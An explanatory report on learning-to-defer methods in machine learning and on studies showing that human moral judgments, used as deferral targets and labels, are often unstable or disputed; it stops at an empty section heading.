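# Learning to defer when human judges are inconsistent and disagree

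## How learning to defer works and what it assumes about the human

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a computer program and a person. The program learns from past cases whether to decide each new case itself or pass it to the person. In content moderation, for example, software might remove posts that plainly break a platform's rules and send the rest to human moderators. In radiology, software might read the easy chest X-rays and leave the others to a radiologist.

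Researchers developed learning to defer for questions that have a correct answer regardless of opinion, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Dividing the work between a model and a person is also attractive for questions such as whether a post is hateful or a lie was excusable. People disagree on these questions, and one person may answer differently a week later. The mathematics was not designed for such disagreement and inconsistency, and it fits them poorly in places.

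A case, such as the text of a post, is x. The machine's answer is h(x), where h is a classifier, a program that picks one answer from a fixed list. The judge is the person who can be given a case (the technical literature says "expert"), and the judge's answer is m. The correct label, y, is the target against which both answers are scored. The deferral rule, which the literature often calls a rejector, is r. The machine answers when r(x) = 0, and the judge answers when r(x) = 1.

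### The reject option

The oldest version of the idea has no judge in it. Chow (1957) was working on machines that read printed characters, and he let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned a loss to each outcome (a correct reading, an error, a rejection) and looked for the rule with the lowest expected loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows how the error rate and the rejection rate trade off under the best such rule. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) gives the usual ordering of the losses, in which a correct answer has the lowest, an error the highest, and a rejection falls in between. Let the loss be 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c for a rejection.

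Chow's rule then follows from comparing the expected loss of answering with the loss of refusing. Suppose the machine has the true P(y | x), the probability of each possible label given the case. Its best guess is the most likely label, which is wrong with probability 1 minus the largest P(y | x). That probability is also the expected loss of answering, while refusing always has a loss of c. The machine should therefore refuse whenever the largest P(y | x) is at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) uses c = 0.2 as an example. The machine then answers only when its best guess has a probability above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the same rule for other measures of loss, with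 the machine refusing whenever the expected loss of its answer reaches c.

The rule is optimal when the probabilities are exact, but *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* warns against using it when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. The constant c is the more important limitation here. It represents everything that happens after the refusal, so every refused case carries the same penalty, whether the person who receives it handles such cases well or badly.

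### Modelling the person who takes over

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced the fixed penalty for refusing a case with the human judge's own loss on that case. Madras and colleagues pointed out that in most working systems somebody still has to decide the cases the machine passes on, and that person is better at some cases than at others. Their example is a program that detects melanoma but is less accurate and less confident on the non-pigmented kind. Under Chow's rule, it passes those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain prediction. They proved that the older method is the special case in which the judge has the same loss on every case. They treated the judge as a black box whom the designer cannot retrain and who may have information the machine lacks.

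One of their tests used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. They trained a second program to act as an "inconsistent" judge, flipping its answers with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age. The system learned to defer more on older defendants and less on younger ones. The best combinations of machine and judge beat either alone, even though this judge was less accurate overall than the machine. This is a good result, but inconsistency here is a matter of error. The data record whether each defendant reoffended, so a flip from a right answer to a wrong one can be counted as a mistake without asking whether the judge had reconsidered.

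Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the problem into the form that most later work uses. The loss on a single case is

(1 − r(x)) · I[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) · I[m ≠ y]

where I[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When the machine keeps the case, r(x) is 0, the second term vanishes, and the loss is 1 if the machine is wrong. When the judge takes it, the first term vanishes and the loss is 1 if the judge is wrong. Averaged over all cases and over the answers the judge might give, the loss is the share of cases that machine and judge together get wrong.

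The best possible rule falls out in the same way as Chow's. For a given x, keeping the case carries an expected loss of 1 minus the largest P(y | x). Handing it over carries an expected loss of 1 − P(m = y | x), where P(m = y | x) is the probability that the judge is right on a case like this. So:

defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y | x).

Learning to defer replaces Chow's fixed threshold with the judge's chance of being correct, which varies from case to case. Suppose the machine's best guess on a post has a 70% chance of being correct, while the judge is right on 80% of such posts. On 100 such posts, the machine would make about 30 errors and the judge about 20, so the judge gets the case. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty for using the judge's time. With a penalty of 0.15 per case, the expected loss is 0.35 if the judge decides and 0.30 if the machine does, so the machine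 keeps the case. The judge can be more accurate than even an ideal machine, because the judge may know things that are not in x.

### Training the two parts together

This loss is hard to minimize directly. A small change to the model usually leaves the number of errors the same, so the error count gives no indication of how to adjust the model. The standard solution is to train with a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is easier to minimize and whose minimum leads to the same decisions as the original loss.

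Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer. If there are K labels, the model produces K + 1 scores, one for each label and one for "defer". The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1. Write s(y) for the share on the correct label and s(defer) for the share on deferral. The loss on one training case is then

−log s(y) − I[m = y] · log s(defer).

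The first term rewards the model for putting weight on the correct label, as in training an ordinary classifier. The second rewards it for putting weight on deferral, but only in cases the judge got right. If the judge was wrong, the second term is zero and the case only trains the classifier. If the judge was right, increasing one reward reduces the other, because the weights must sum to 1. The more often the judge is right, the more weight the model learns to put on deferral.

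At the minimum, each label's share is its probability P(y | x) divided by 1 + P(m = y | x), and deferral's share is P(m = y | x) divided by the same number. In the example, the divisor is 1.8. Deferral gets 0.80/1.8, about 0.44, the machine's best guess gets 0.70/1.8, about 0.39, and the remaining labels together get 0.17. Deferral has the largest share, so the case goes to the judge, as the optimal rule requires.

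A surrogate loss is called consistent if minimizing it always gives the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss of Madras and colleagues to more than two labels and proved that it is not consistent. In an image-recognition test, that loss led to almost no deferral for most of the judges they tried, because the classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the judge's loss stayed the same.

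Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, generalized the surrogate to several judges. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) discuss how minimizing the 2020 version may fail to find a model that makes no errors with the judge's help, even when the chosen type of model includes one, and they give losses for several judges that fix this. Both papers let the penalty for deferring be almost any function of the case and its label, though a common choice is still whether the judge's answer matches y. Their guarantees concern minimizing a loss defined by y and don't address where y comes from.

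### Where the 80% came from

Somebody must have collected past cases like this one, each with the judge's answer m and the correct label y, and counted how often the two matched. In training, the I[m = y] term in the surrogate loss does this counting. Without y, neither the 80% nor the 70% could be calculated.

The label y is used to train the classifier, through the first term of the surrogate, and to score the judge, through the second. It is also used to test the finished system, since "accuracy" means the share of final answers that match y. In a standard experiment all three uses draw on one set of labels, so the test cannot expose a systematic error in them. The classifier learns the error, a judge who avoids it is scored as unreliable, and the system still gets high accuracy.

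This may be a tolerable risk for a scan or a bail record. Mozannar and Sontag also ran an experiment on hate speech, using 24,783 tweets from *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. For that paper, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) paid workers on CrowdFlower, a website for small online tasks, to mark each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither. The majority decision became the label, y, and a tweet without a majority got no label. According to *HateCheck* (2020), a later work that reused the data, 92.0% of the tweets had three workers and the rest had between four and nine, so for most tweets, agreement between two workers was enough to determine the label treated as correct.

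The workers often disagreed about which tweets were hate speech. A majority chose that label for about 5% of the tweets, and all the workers did so for only 1.3%. So for roughly three quarters of the tweets labelled "hate speech", at least one worker had chosen a different label, and the final label doesn't record that disagreement. When Davidson and colleagues read through their classifier's apparent errors, they found tweets that the workers had perhaps mislabelled, and a few in which the classifier had correctly identified hate speech that the workers seemed to have missed. The scoring counted these as classifier errors.

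Mozannar and Sontag simulated the human judges with a procedure that returned the dataset's label with a set probability, which could depend on whether the tweet appeared to be in African-American English. The first judge was right 90% of the time on both groups of tweets. The second dropped to 75% on tweets that appeared to be in African-American English, and the third dropped to 75% on the other tweets. With the first judge, the combined system reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the judge alone and 88.3% for the classifier alone.

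This is a fair test of the algorithm, which had to find where a judge was weak and did so about as well as the best competing method. It is weak evidence about deferring to people on hate speech, because the simulated judge departs from the label at random, as often on a tweet that all the workers agreed about as on one that split them two to one. A human moderator would presumably have reasons for departing from the label, and would do so mostly on the tweets that split the workers. Researchers still usually simulate the judge. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), which studies judges whose reliability changes over time, also used a simulated judge for its hate speech test.

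Mozannar and Sontag used a more realistic judge in another experiment, on photographs of everyday things such as cats and horses. They had about fifty answers from online workers for each photograph and drew one at random as the judge's answer. The variation in these answers comes from real people, but each draw may come from a different worker, so the "judge" is a group rather than one person. The target is also still a fact about what the photograph shows.

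If y was a majority vote of this kind for the post that went to the judge, the 80% is the rate at which the judge sides with the majority, and the 70% is the machine's chance of predicting the majority's verdict. The algebra is unchanged, so the case still goes to the judge. But the system is now optimizing for agreement with a small group of workers assembled to build the dataset. If the judge disagrees with the majority because she sees something the workers missed, that counts as an error.

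### Three kinds of variation

Whether a majority vote is a reasonable stand-in for a correct answer depends on why the answers vary. They can vary for three quite different reasons.

A moderator may approve a joke about a politician's illness, then remove the same joke three weeks later because she has forgotten her first decision. The standard loss allows for inconsistency in the human's answer, m, because it averages over the answers a judge might give. If the label, y, is a fact, inconsistency only makes the judge less accurate. The problem arises when y is also someone's answer on a particular day. Whichever of the moderator's two decisions was recorded as the label, the other counts as an error.

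**One person across wordings.** Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. A man says yes when asked whether the doctors should give it to the younger patient. The same afternoon, he says no when asked whether they should deny it to the older patient. Both questions describe the same choice, but they count as separate cases because the input x is the text itself, and no term in the loss connects them. A system could learn his answer to each wording and get a perfect score on both, and neither training nor testing would detect that the answers conflict.

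Different people can disagree even when each is consistent. For example, one nurse may think a colleague's lie to a dying man about his son's arrest was kind, while another thinks it was a betrayal. Each would give the same answer tomorrow and under any fair wording, so there is no inconsistency to average out by asking again. P(m = y | x) has no value here until somebody decides whose answer counts as y. If it is the first nurse's, she is always right on this case and the second nurse is always wrong.

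## Measuring how consistent the judges are

Suppose three moderators each review a post once, and two vote to remove it while one votes to keep it. The third moderator may have a settled view that the post should stay, or she might have voted to remove it on another day. A single vote from each moderator is consistent with both explanations, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask the same people about the same post again.

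People who build datasets seldom measure how often annotators, the people who label the examples, agree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and found that researchers rarely report this. They usually judge whether labels are reliable by how often different annotators agree with each other. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) raises the same concern about hate speech. Hate speech labels depend on the annotator's emotional and moral reactions, yet most projects assume without checking that an annotator's labels would stay the same over time.

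Moral psychologists have published more detailed figures, though not many. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they knew of only one earlier study, by Helzer and colleagues (2017), that had directly tested whether people repeat their moral judgments. Surdina and Sanborn studied a similar question in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement* (2017).

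### Running a repeat-question study

To measure consistency, researchers show people some cases, wait, show them the same cases again and count the changed answers. Most of the design effort goes into preventing people from recognizing a case and repeating their earlier answer from memory. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, and only six pairs of patients recurred from one session to the next. In the second of their two studies, a session consisted of 46 random pairs, the six repeated pairs shown twice each, and two attention checks. The researchers also swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order in which their features were listed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong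 had only six scenarios in total, too few to hide repeated cases among new ones, so between sessions they replaced the characters' names with others matched for gender, ethnicity and length.

Changes like these must not alter anything morally relevant. Moving a patient from left to right is safe, but if "give it to the younger patient" becomes "deny it to the older patient", a changed answer could come from the passing of time or from the wording. A study can measure both effects by keeping the wording fixed for one set of repeated cases and varying it for another.

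The gap between sessions is a compromise, because people retested after an hour may remember their answers and look more consistent than they are, while people retested after a year may have learned something or changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong waited six to eight days, while Boerstler and colleagues ran sessions five days a week.

Some of the repeated cases should be easy. If almost everyone favours the same patient, a person who switches between sessions has probably misread the question or clicked the wrong button, so easy cases give a rough measure of carelessness. The rest should divide people, and finding them requires a pilot study. Boerstler and colleagues meant three of the repeated pairs in their first study to divide people, but on two of them about 92% of answers favoured the same patient.

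A consistency study for a deferral system should test the people who will receive the cases, and should ask them for the same kind of answer that the system will ask for. For example, a moderator who must either remove or keep a post should make that choice in the study too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used a seven-point scale but suggested that future studies offer two options, because a rating one point off the middle might be a weak opinion or no opinion.

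Measuring one judge's consistency on one case takes many repetitions. Suppose a moderator votes to remove a post in eight sessions out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so she could be voting to remove it almost every time or only about half the time. Ten sessions is already a lot to ask of each judge, so researchers mostly report averages over people and cases.

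### Correlation, reversals, stability and agreement

The most common measure in psychology is the test-retest correlation. Let aᵢ be person i's rating of a case in the first session and bᵢ the same person's rating in the second, with ā and b̄ the averages over everyone. Then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²].

The correlation is 1 if the second ratings rise in a straight line with the first, and around 0 if the first ratings don't help predict the second. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as good enough, but that figure is only a convention.

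Each rating enters the formula as a distance from that session's average, so the correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, not whether they keep their opinions. For example, three people might rate an act on a scale where 1 means it should definitely be done, 4 is neutral, and 7 means it definitely should not be done. If they answer 5, 6 and 7, and a week later answer 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is exactly 1, even though all three went from opposing the act to supporting it. If four people answer 6, 7, 7, 6 and then 7, 6, 7, 6, the correlation is 0, even though all four thought the act wrong both times.

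The reversal rate is the share of repeated answers that change sides. On a seven-point scale, a reversal is a move across the midpoint. With only two options, it is any change of answer.

A person's stability on a case is the share of repeated presentations on which they give their most frequent answer. Someone who chooses the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable. With two options the figure cannot fall below 50%, and with few repetitions it overstates consistency. A person who tosses a coin every time will average 75% if the case appears twice, 62% if it appears ten times and 59% if it appears twenty times. Stability figures are therefore not directly comparable between studies that used different numbers of repetitions.

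A judge's stability is the probability p that she gives her usual answer to a case. Her reversal rate is the probability that two of her answers to that case differ, which is 2p(1 − p) if each occasion is independent of the others. A judge who is 90% stable therefore has a reversal rate of 18%. The difference matters when a past answer serves as the correct label, because this judge will match her own earlier label only 82% of the time. A system that always predicted her usual answer would match a new answer from her 90% of the time, which is the noise ceiling for this judge and this case.

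There are several ways to measure agreement between people. Boerstler and colleagues report the share of all answers to a case that favour the more popular patient, which is close to what this report calls the population split. Other measures compare pairs of people, and two common ones, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, also correct for matches expected by chance. None of these measures requires anyone to judge the same case twice, which is probably one reason they are much more common than measures of self-agreement.

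### The same six dilemmas, three times

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong studied sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person would save five. They recruited 461 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online research. After they removed people who dropped out or failed an attention check, 288 remained, nearly all of them British. Each participant rated the same six acts twice, six to eight days apart, on a scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it".

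| Dilemma | Correlation | Ratings that changed at all | Ratings that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Transplant | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Shark | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Expedition | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Baby | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

About half of all ratings changed, by an average of nearly two points. About half of these changes affected only the strength of the judgment and don't matter much for a yes-or-no decision, since someone who moves from 6 to 7 still thinks the act is wrong. But 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, moving by 3.6 points on average, which is more than half the length of the scale. Roughly another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint.

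The Transplant dilemma shows why the correlation is a poor guide to reversals. It has the fewest reversals of the six but the second-lowest correlation, so someone choosing cases by correlation would have marked it as one of the least reliable. Only 30% of participants changed their rating of it, but those who reversed moved by 4.6 points on average. Presumably most ratings were bunched at one end of the scale, so a few large moves were enough to lower the correlation.

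The reversals were spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic ones. Of the participants, 46% never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two, and about 5% on three or more. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, about 40% would never have reversed and another 40% would have reversed once. The actual figures are only slightly more uneven, so a system that avoided deferring to the least consistent participants would have removed only a small part of the inconsistency.

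Greater confidence in the second session does not seem to explain why people's ratings changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked at the ratings that changed but stayed on the same side of the scale, and 45% of them had moved towards the ends, about what one would expect if confidence played no part. Greater confidence also could not explain why people crossed from one side to the other.

Study 1b brought participants back for a third session, again after six to eight days, to test whether they had thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for a reason. The analysis included 241 of them. If they had been persuaded, their new opinions should have lasted, but the changes tended not to last. A person who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again before the third, and for reversals the odds were almost five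 times as high. These odds don't show how many people returned to their original answer, but they fit people who keep wavering better than people who have been persuaded.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also gave participants three tests of how much they reflect and how willing they are to revise a belief. None predicted who would change a rating. Two predicted reversals, but weakly and in opposite directions, and one of those two had poor internal consistency in this sample.

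When asked about the previous two weeks, 46.5% of participants said they had thought about the scenarios or discussed them outside the study, and 16.2% said they had changed their minds as a result. Those who said so, and whose ratings did change, accounted for 16.7% of the shifts between the first and second sessions and 16.3% of those between the second and third. Since these shares are close to 16.2%, people who reported a reasoned change of mind shifted about as often as everyone else. Even these shares may overstate how many shifts were reasoned, because the same people could also have changed other ratings for no reason. But the shares could also be too low, because people are often poor at explaining their own judgments, and some may have forgotten or never noticed what persuaded them.

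Answers were somewhat steadier between the second and third sessions than between the first and second. The average correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.74, and reversals fell from 14% to 12%. The less consistent participants may have dropped out, or answering the same question repeatedly may settle people's opinions. If repetition does have this effect, a long study that repeats questions will make judges more consistent on those cases.

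### Who should get the kidney

A deferral system more often has people choose between two actions, as in the kidney study, than between acting and doing nothing, as in a sacrificial dilemma. Boerstler and colleagues ran the kidney study twice with different features. In Study One, the patients differed in decades of life gained, number of dependent children, past drinking and number of serious crimes committed. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, working hours after the operation and weight.

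Both samples were small. The researchers recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but analysed only those who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions, which left 19 and 52. People willing to judge hundreds of kidney patients over two weeks are probably more conscientious than most, so the figures may overstate how consistent people are in general.

In one contested pair in Study Two, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, would be able to work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependents, had waited three years, would be able to work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose patient A in 52.9% of their answers. Average stability was 85.8%, 86.4% and 87.9% on the three contested pairs, compared with between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three easy pairs. Study One had only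 one pair that truly divided people, with 59% of answers for one patient, and stability on it was 89.7%.

Individual stability varied widely around the averages. An appendix table breaks it down for the contested pairs, though its rows add up to 55 people, not 52. On each pair, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while three or four were less than 60% stable. Only five participants in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six repeated pairs.

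Stability of 86% means that 14% of answers depart from a person's usual choice. This isn't directly comparable to the 14% average reversal rate in the sacrificial dilemmas, which measures how often two answers from the same person differ. For the pair described above, the stability figures imply that two answers from the same participant would differ about 19% of the time, assuming each occasion was independent and allowing for differences between people. The kidney question also had no midpoint, so participants who couldn't decide had to choose a patient anyway.

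Much of the variation for this same pair comes from differences between people. Two answers from the same person would match about 81% of the time, while two picked at random from the whole group would match only about half the time, barely above chance. Most participants had a fairly steady opinion about these two patients, but they often disagreed with each other.

Boerstler and colleagues also looked for differences over a wider range of questions. They trained a separate program on each participant's answers from each session, then compared the choices the programs predicted for every possible pair of patients. In Study Two, programs trained on different sessions of the same participant made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for programs trained on different participants. The small gap surprised the researchers, since one would expect people to agree with themselves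 much more than with others.

That comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are. Each single-session program had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the programs used to compare participants drew on all of a person's sessions. With so few answers, programs will differ even if the person doesn't. The researchers checked this with an artificial participant that always applied the same rules, and its single-session programs agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. The real participants fell 9 points short of this, which is good evidence that they varied from session to session. The 6-point gap between self-agreement and agreement with others is much weaker evidence, because the two figures come from different amounts of data.

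Participants were least consistent when the two patients seemed about equally deserving to them. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, added up the weights to score each patient, and took the difference between the two scores. On the contested pairs, people with a larger difference were more stable (rank correlation 0.54). The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. One easy pair differed on all five features, as the contested pairs did, and people were 99% stable on it.

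An average over all cases is therefore the wrong measure of a judge's stability for learning to defer. Average stability over the six repeated pairs in Study Two was 93.1%, but a machine can learn to answer the easy pairs itself, and the cases it hands over are likely to be those on which people waver. A judge who is 93% stable in testing may be only 86% stable on the cases she receives.

### Steady tendencies and unsteady verdicts

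Some measures of moral judgment are much steadier than this. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) review a method that estimates three tendencies from a person's answers to dilemmas: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a preference for doing nothing. Each dilemma comes in four versions, which vary whether the benefits of acting are larger or smaller than the costs and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the action. People score high on sensitivity to consequences if their answers follow the costs and benefits, and high on sensitivity to norms if their answers follow the norm.

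Luke and Gawronski (2021) tested American workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, twice over a month. Gawronski and Ng report that the correlation between the two tests was 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms. The preference for inaction was less stable, at 0.41, partly because people's answers gave a less coherent measure of it.

These results are compatible with frequent reversals because a tendency is estimated from many answers. Suppose a woman approves of the action in 14 dilemmas out of 24, and a month later each of her answers has a 14% chance of reversing. She will lose about two of her approvals and gain one or two new ones. Three or four of her answers will have changed, but her total will still be around 13 or 14, so a score based on it will hardly move. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also suggest that, in their own data,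 influences that disturb a judgment about one dilemma mostly cancel out over several.

Averaging also complicates Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison with the study by Helzer and colleagues, who asked for yes-or-no answers to five sacrificial dilemmas and asked some of the participants again at least eight days later. Both studies report a correlation of 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat theirs as a replication. But the earlier figure compares each person's average over the five dilemmas in the two sessions, while theirs is the average of six correlations for single dilemmas. An average of several answers should normally be steadier than one answer, so the two figures match partly by coincidence.

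A person's steady tendencies may help a deferral system predict which side they will usually take on a new case. But someone with steady tendencies can still answer the same case differently on different occasions. A nurse, for example, may care about honesty as much in December as in November and still give two different answers about one particular lie. Because the system hands over one case at a time and acts on one answer, the reversal rate for that case determines how often asking again would have produced a different decision.

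### Whether the instability is real

The easy pairs are the best evidence that inattention caused little of the instability on the contested pairs. Boerstler and colleagues had good reasons to suspect inattention, since their participants answered 60 similar questions a day for money. But people who clicked at random on a sizeable share of the questions would have switched their answers on the easy pairs too, and those answers were over 99% stable on average. Random clicking on about 2% of the questions would be enough to explain the few switches on the easy pairs, and it would account for only about one percentage point of the instability on the contested pairs.

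This doesn't rule out shallow reading, because a quick glance may be enough for an easy pair but not for a hard one. If shallow reading were the main cause, slower answers should have been more stable. But average stability barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.1%, when the analysis was restricted to answers that took at least nine seconds. On the contested pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the rest took 9.1. This suggests that people were struggling with a close decision more than they were rushing.

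Measurement error is harder to dismiss. People may have steady opinions that a questionnaire fails to capture, perhaps because they mark the wrong point on the scale or interpret its points differently from one week to the next. Accidental choices were probably rare in the kidney study. Participants in Study Two had to confirm each choice, and they changed their answer at that step on fewer than 2% of the repeated questions. The seven-point scale in the dilemma study left more room for error, especially near the middle. But reversals in that study covered 3.6 points on average, too far for most of them to be small slips around the midpoint.

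How much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong object to studies that use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian, because about one participant in seven would be classified differently a week later. A deferral system has a similar problem, because it normally asks one judge once. To a person whose post is removed, it makes little difference whether the moderator changed her mind or gave an answer that didn't reflect her opinion.

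The cases are also artificial. Few people ever have to decide whether to kill one person to save five, and psychologists have long complained that participants don't take such scenarios seriously. If judgments about dilemmas were unusually unstable, the figures would be a poor guide to ordinary moral questions. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared sacrificial dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements and found that all of them performed similarly on three measures of stability. Published correlations for one of the questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, range from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. The figures for dilemmas are not unusual by comparison, although the studies differ in their scales and in the time between sessions.

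But none of those questions had consequences, and people may be more consistent about things that matter to them. Luttrell and Togans (2021) ran five longitudinal studies of attitudes on 19 topics and found that people's attitudes lasted longer if they saw them as moral. The effect held after they controlled for certainty, importance and knowledge, though it varied by topic. Attitudes to whole topics are closer to general tendencies than to single verdicts, however. A moderator with a lasting moral objection to racism could still waver over whether a particular joke is racist.

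People's judgments may also really change with their circumstances. A participant might be tired in one session and alert in the next, or have just talked to someone with strong opinions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list emotions, wording and social pressure among the possible causes, but didn't measure any of them. The evidence on haste and distraction is mixed. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that time pressure reduced sensitivity to consequences in one experiment, while a demanding memory task only strengthened the preference for inaction in two experiments. A team that records the time of day, the length of the shift and the number of cases already decided could at least check whether its own judges' reversals vary with any of these.

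All of these figures come from members of the public answering questions online. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that trained ethicists might be more consistent, but that several irrelevant influences on ordinary people's moral judgments have also been found in moral philosophers. Boerstler and colleagues expect that doctors or kidney patients might show a different amount of instability, with different causes. Neither team tested any of these groups.

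## Telling noise from changed minds and from conflicts of value

A reversal rate measures how often answers change, but the right response depends on why they change. Suppose a moderator sees the same post mocking a politician in six weekly sessions, and votes to remove it in the first four and keep it in the last two. If the last two votes were slips, the best label is "remove", which is also her majority vote. But if she decided on reflection that such mockery deserves more protection, the best label is "keep". A system trained on her majority vote would then count her considered opinion as an error and learn to defer to her less.

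She might also waver because the post is a reply and she can't tell whether its author is making a threat or quoting one. Collecting more votes on the same text would only add more guesses, but reading the message it replies to might settle the question.

Suppose two moderators have read everything and still disagree about how much offence a joke should be allowed to cause. Polling more people would give a better estimate of how the population splits, but it could not show that either moderator had made a mistake. The designer can keep both answers, for example in a soft label that records the share of people choosing each, or settle the matter through a procedure such as a vote or a written policy.

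### Four patterns of change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study on a larger scale to see how people's preferences change. They invited participants to five sessions, an average of about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who could differ on eight features, including years of life gained, dependants, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

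Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues measured response stability, which is the same measure as stability in the earlier kidney study. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, depending on the pair. People were most stable on the two lopsided pairs, but even the lowest figure, 6%, is well above the rate of under 1% that Boerstler and colleagues found on their easy pairs. Carelessness may therefore explain more of the instability here, although someone who cares mainly about years of life could find even a lopsided pair close.

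A person can give steady answers to six pairs while changing how they decide the rest, so the researchers also measured model stability. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choice on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

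If the two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants into four groups at the median of each measure, so "stable" here means more stable than the median participant. To see how each group was changing, they estimated how much each feature contributed to a person's choices and calculated the entropy of those contributions. Entropy is zero if only one feature contributes and highest if all eight contribute equally.

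| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from different sessions | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They start with a simple way of deciding and rely more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They start with a more complex way of deciding, then simplify it in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weigh many features throughout, with little change in the weights |
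| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weigh the most features and change the weights considerably between sessions |

People whose answers were stable tended to simplify, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. After dozens of similar questions, participants may have been tired and looked only at the feature they cared about most. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them as they went along. A designer should trust the earlier answers if the cause was fatigue and the later ones if it was learning, but the recorded choices could look the same either way.

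The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models may not have changed their minds at all. The researchers estimated how difficult each pair was for each person with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient a score and treats the choice as partly random:

ln [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = A's score − B's score.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses the higher-scoring patient 98% of the time when the scores differ by 4, 88% when they differ by 2, and 50% when they are equal. So someone whose weights never change will still give different answers when asked about a close pair repeatedly. As in the earlier kidney study, people were less stable on pairs that were close for them. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability was more than random noise, but the model predicts the same pattern from random choice around fixed weights.

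The largest group, the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, is the hardest to interpret. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants either treated each case separately, without trying to be consistent, or answered partly at random. This group also answered faster than the 55 people whose models were stable. The researchers report that the total shift in the group's weights grew strongly over the sessions, but that total is cumulative, so it cannot fall. The group's larger shifts compared with the other groups are better evidence. Even these could come partly from noise, since the earlier kidney study showed that models fitted to only 60 answers differ from session to session even for an artificial participant with fixed rules.

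### What instability does to prediction

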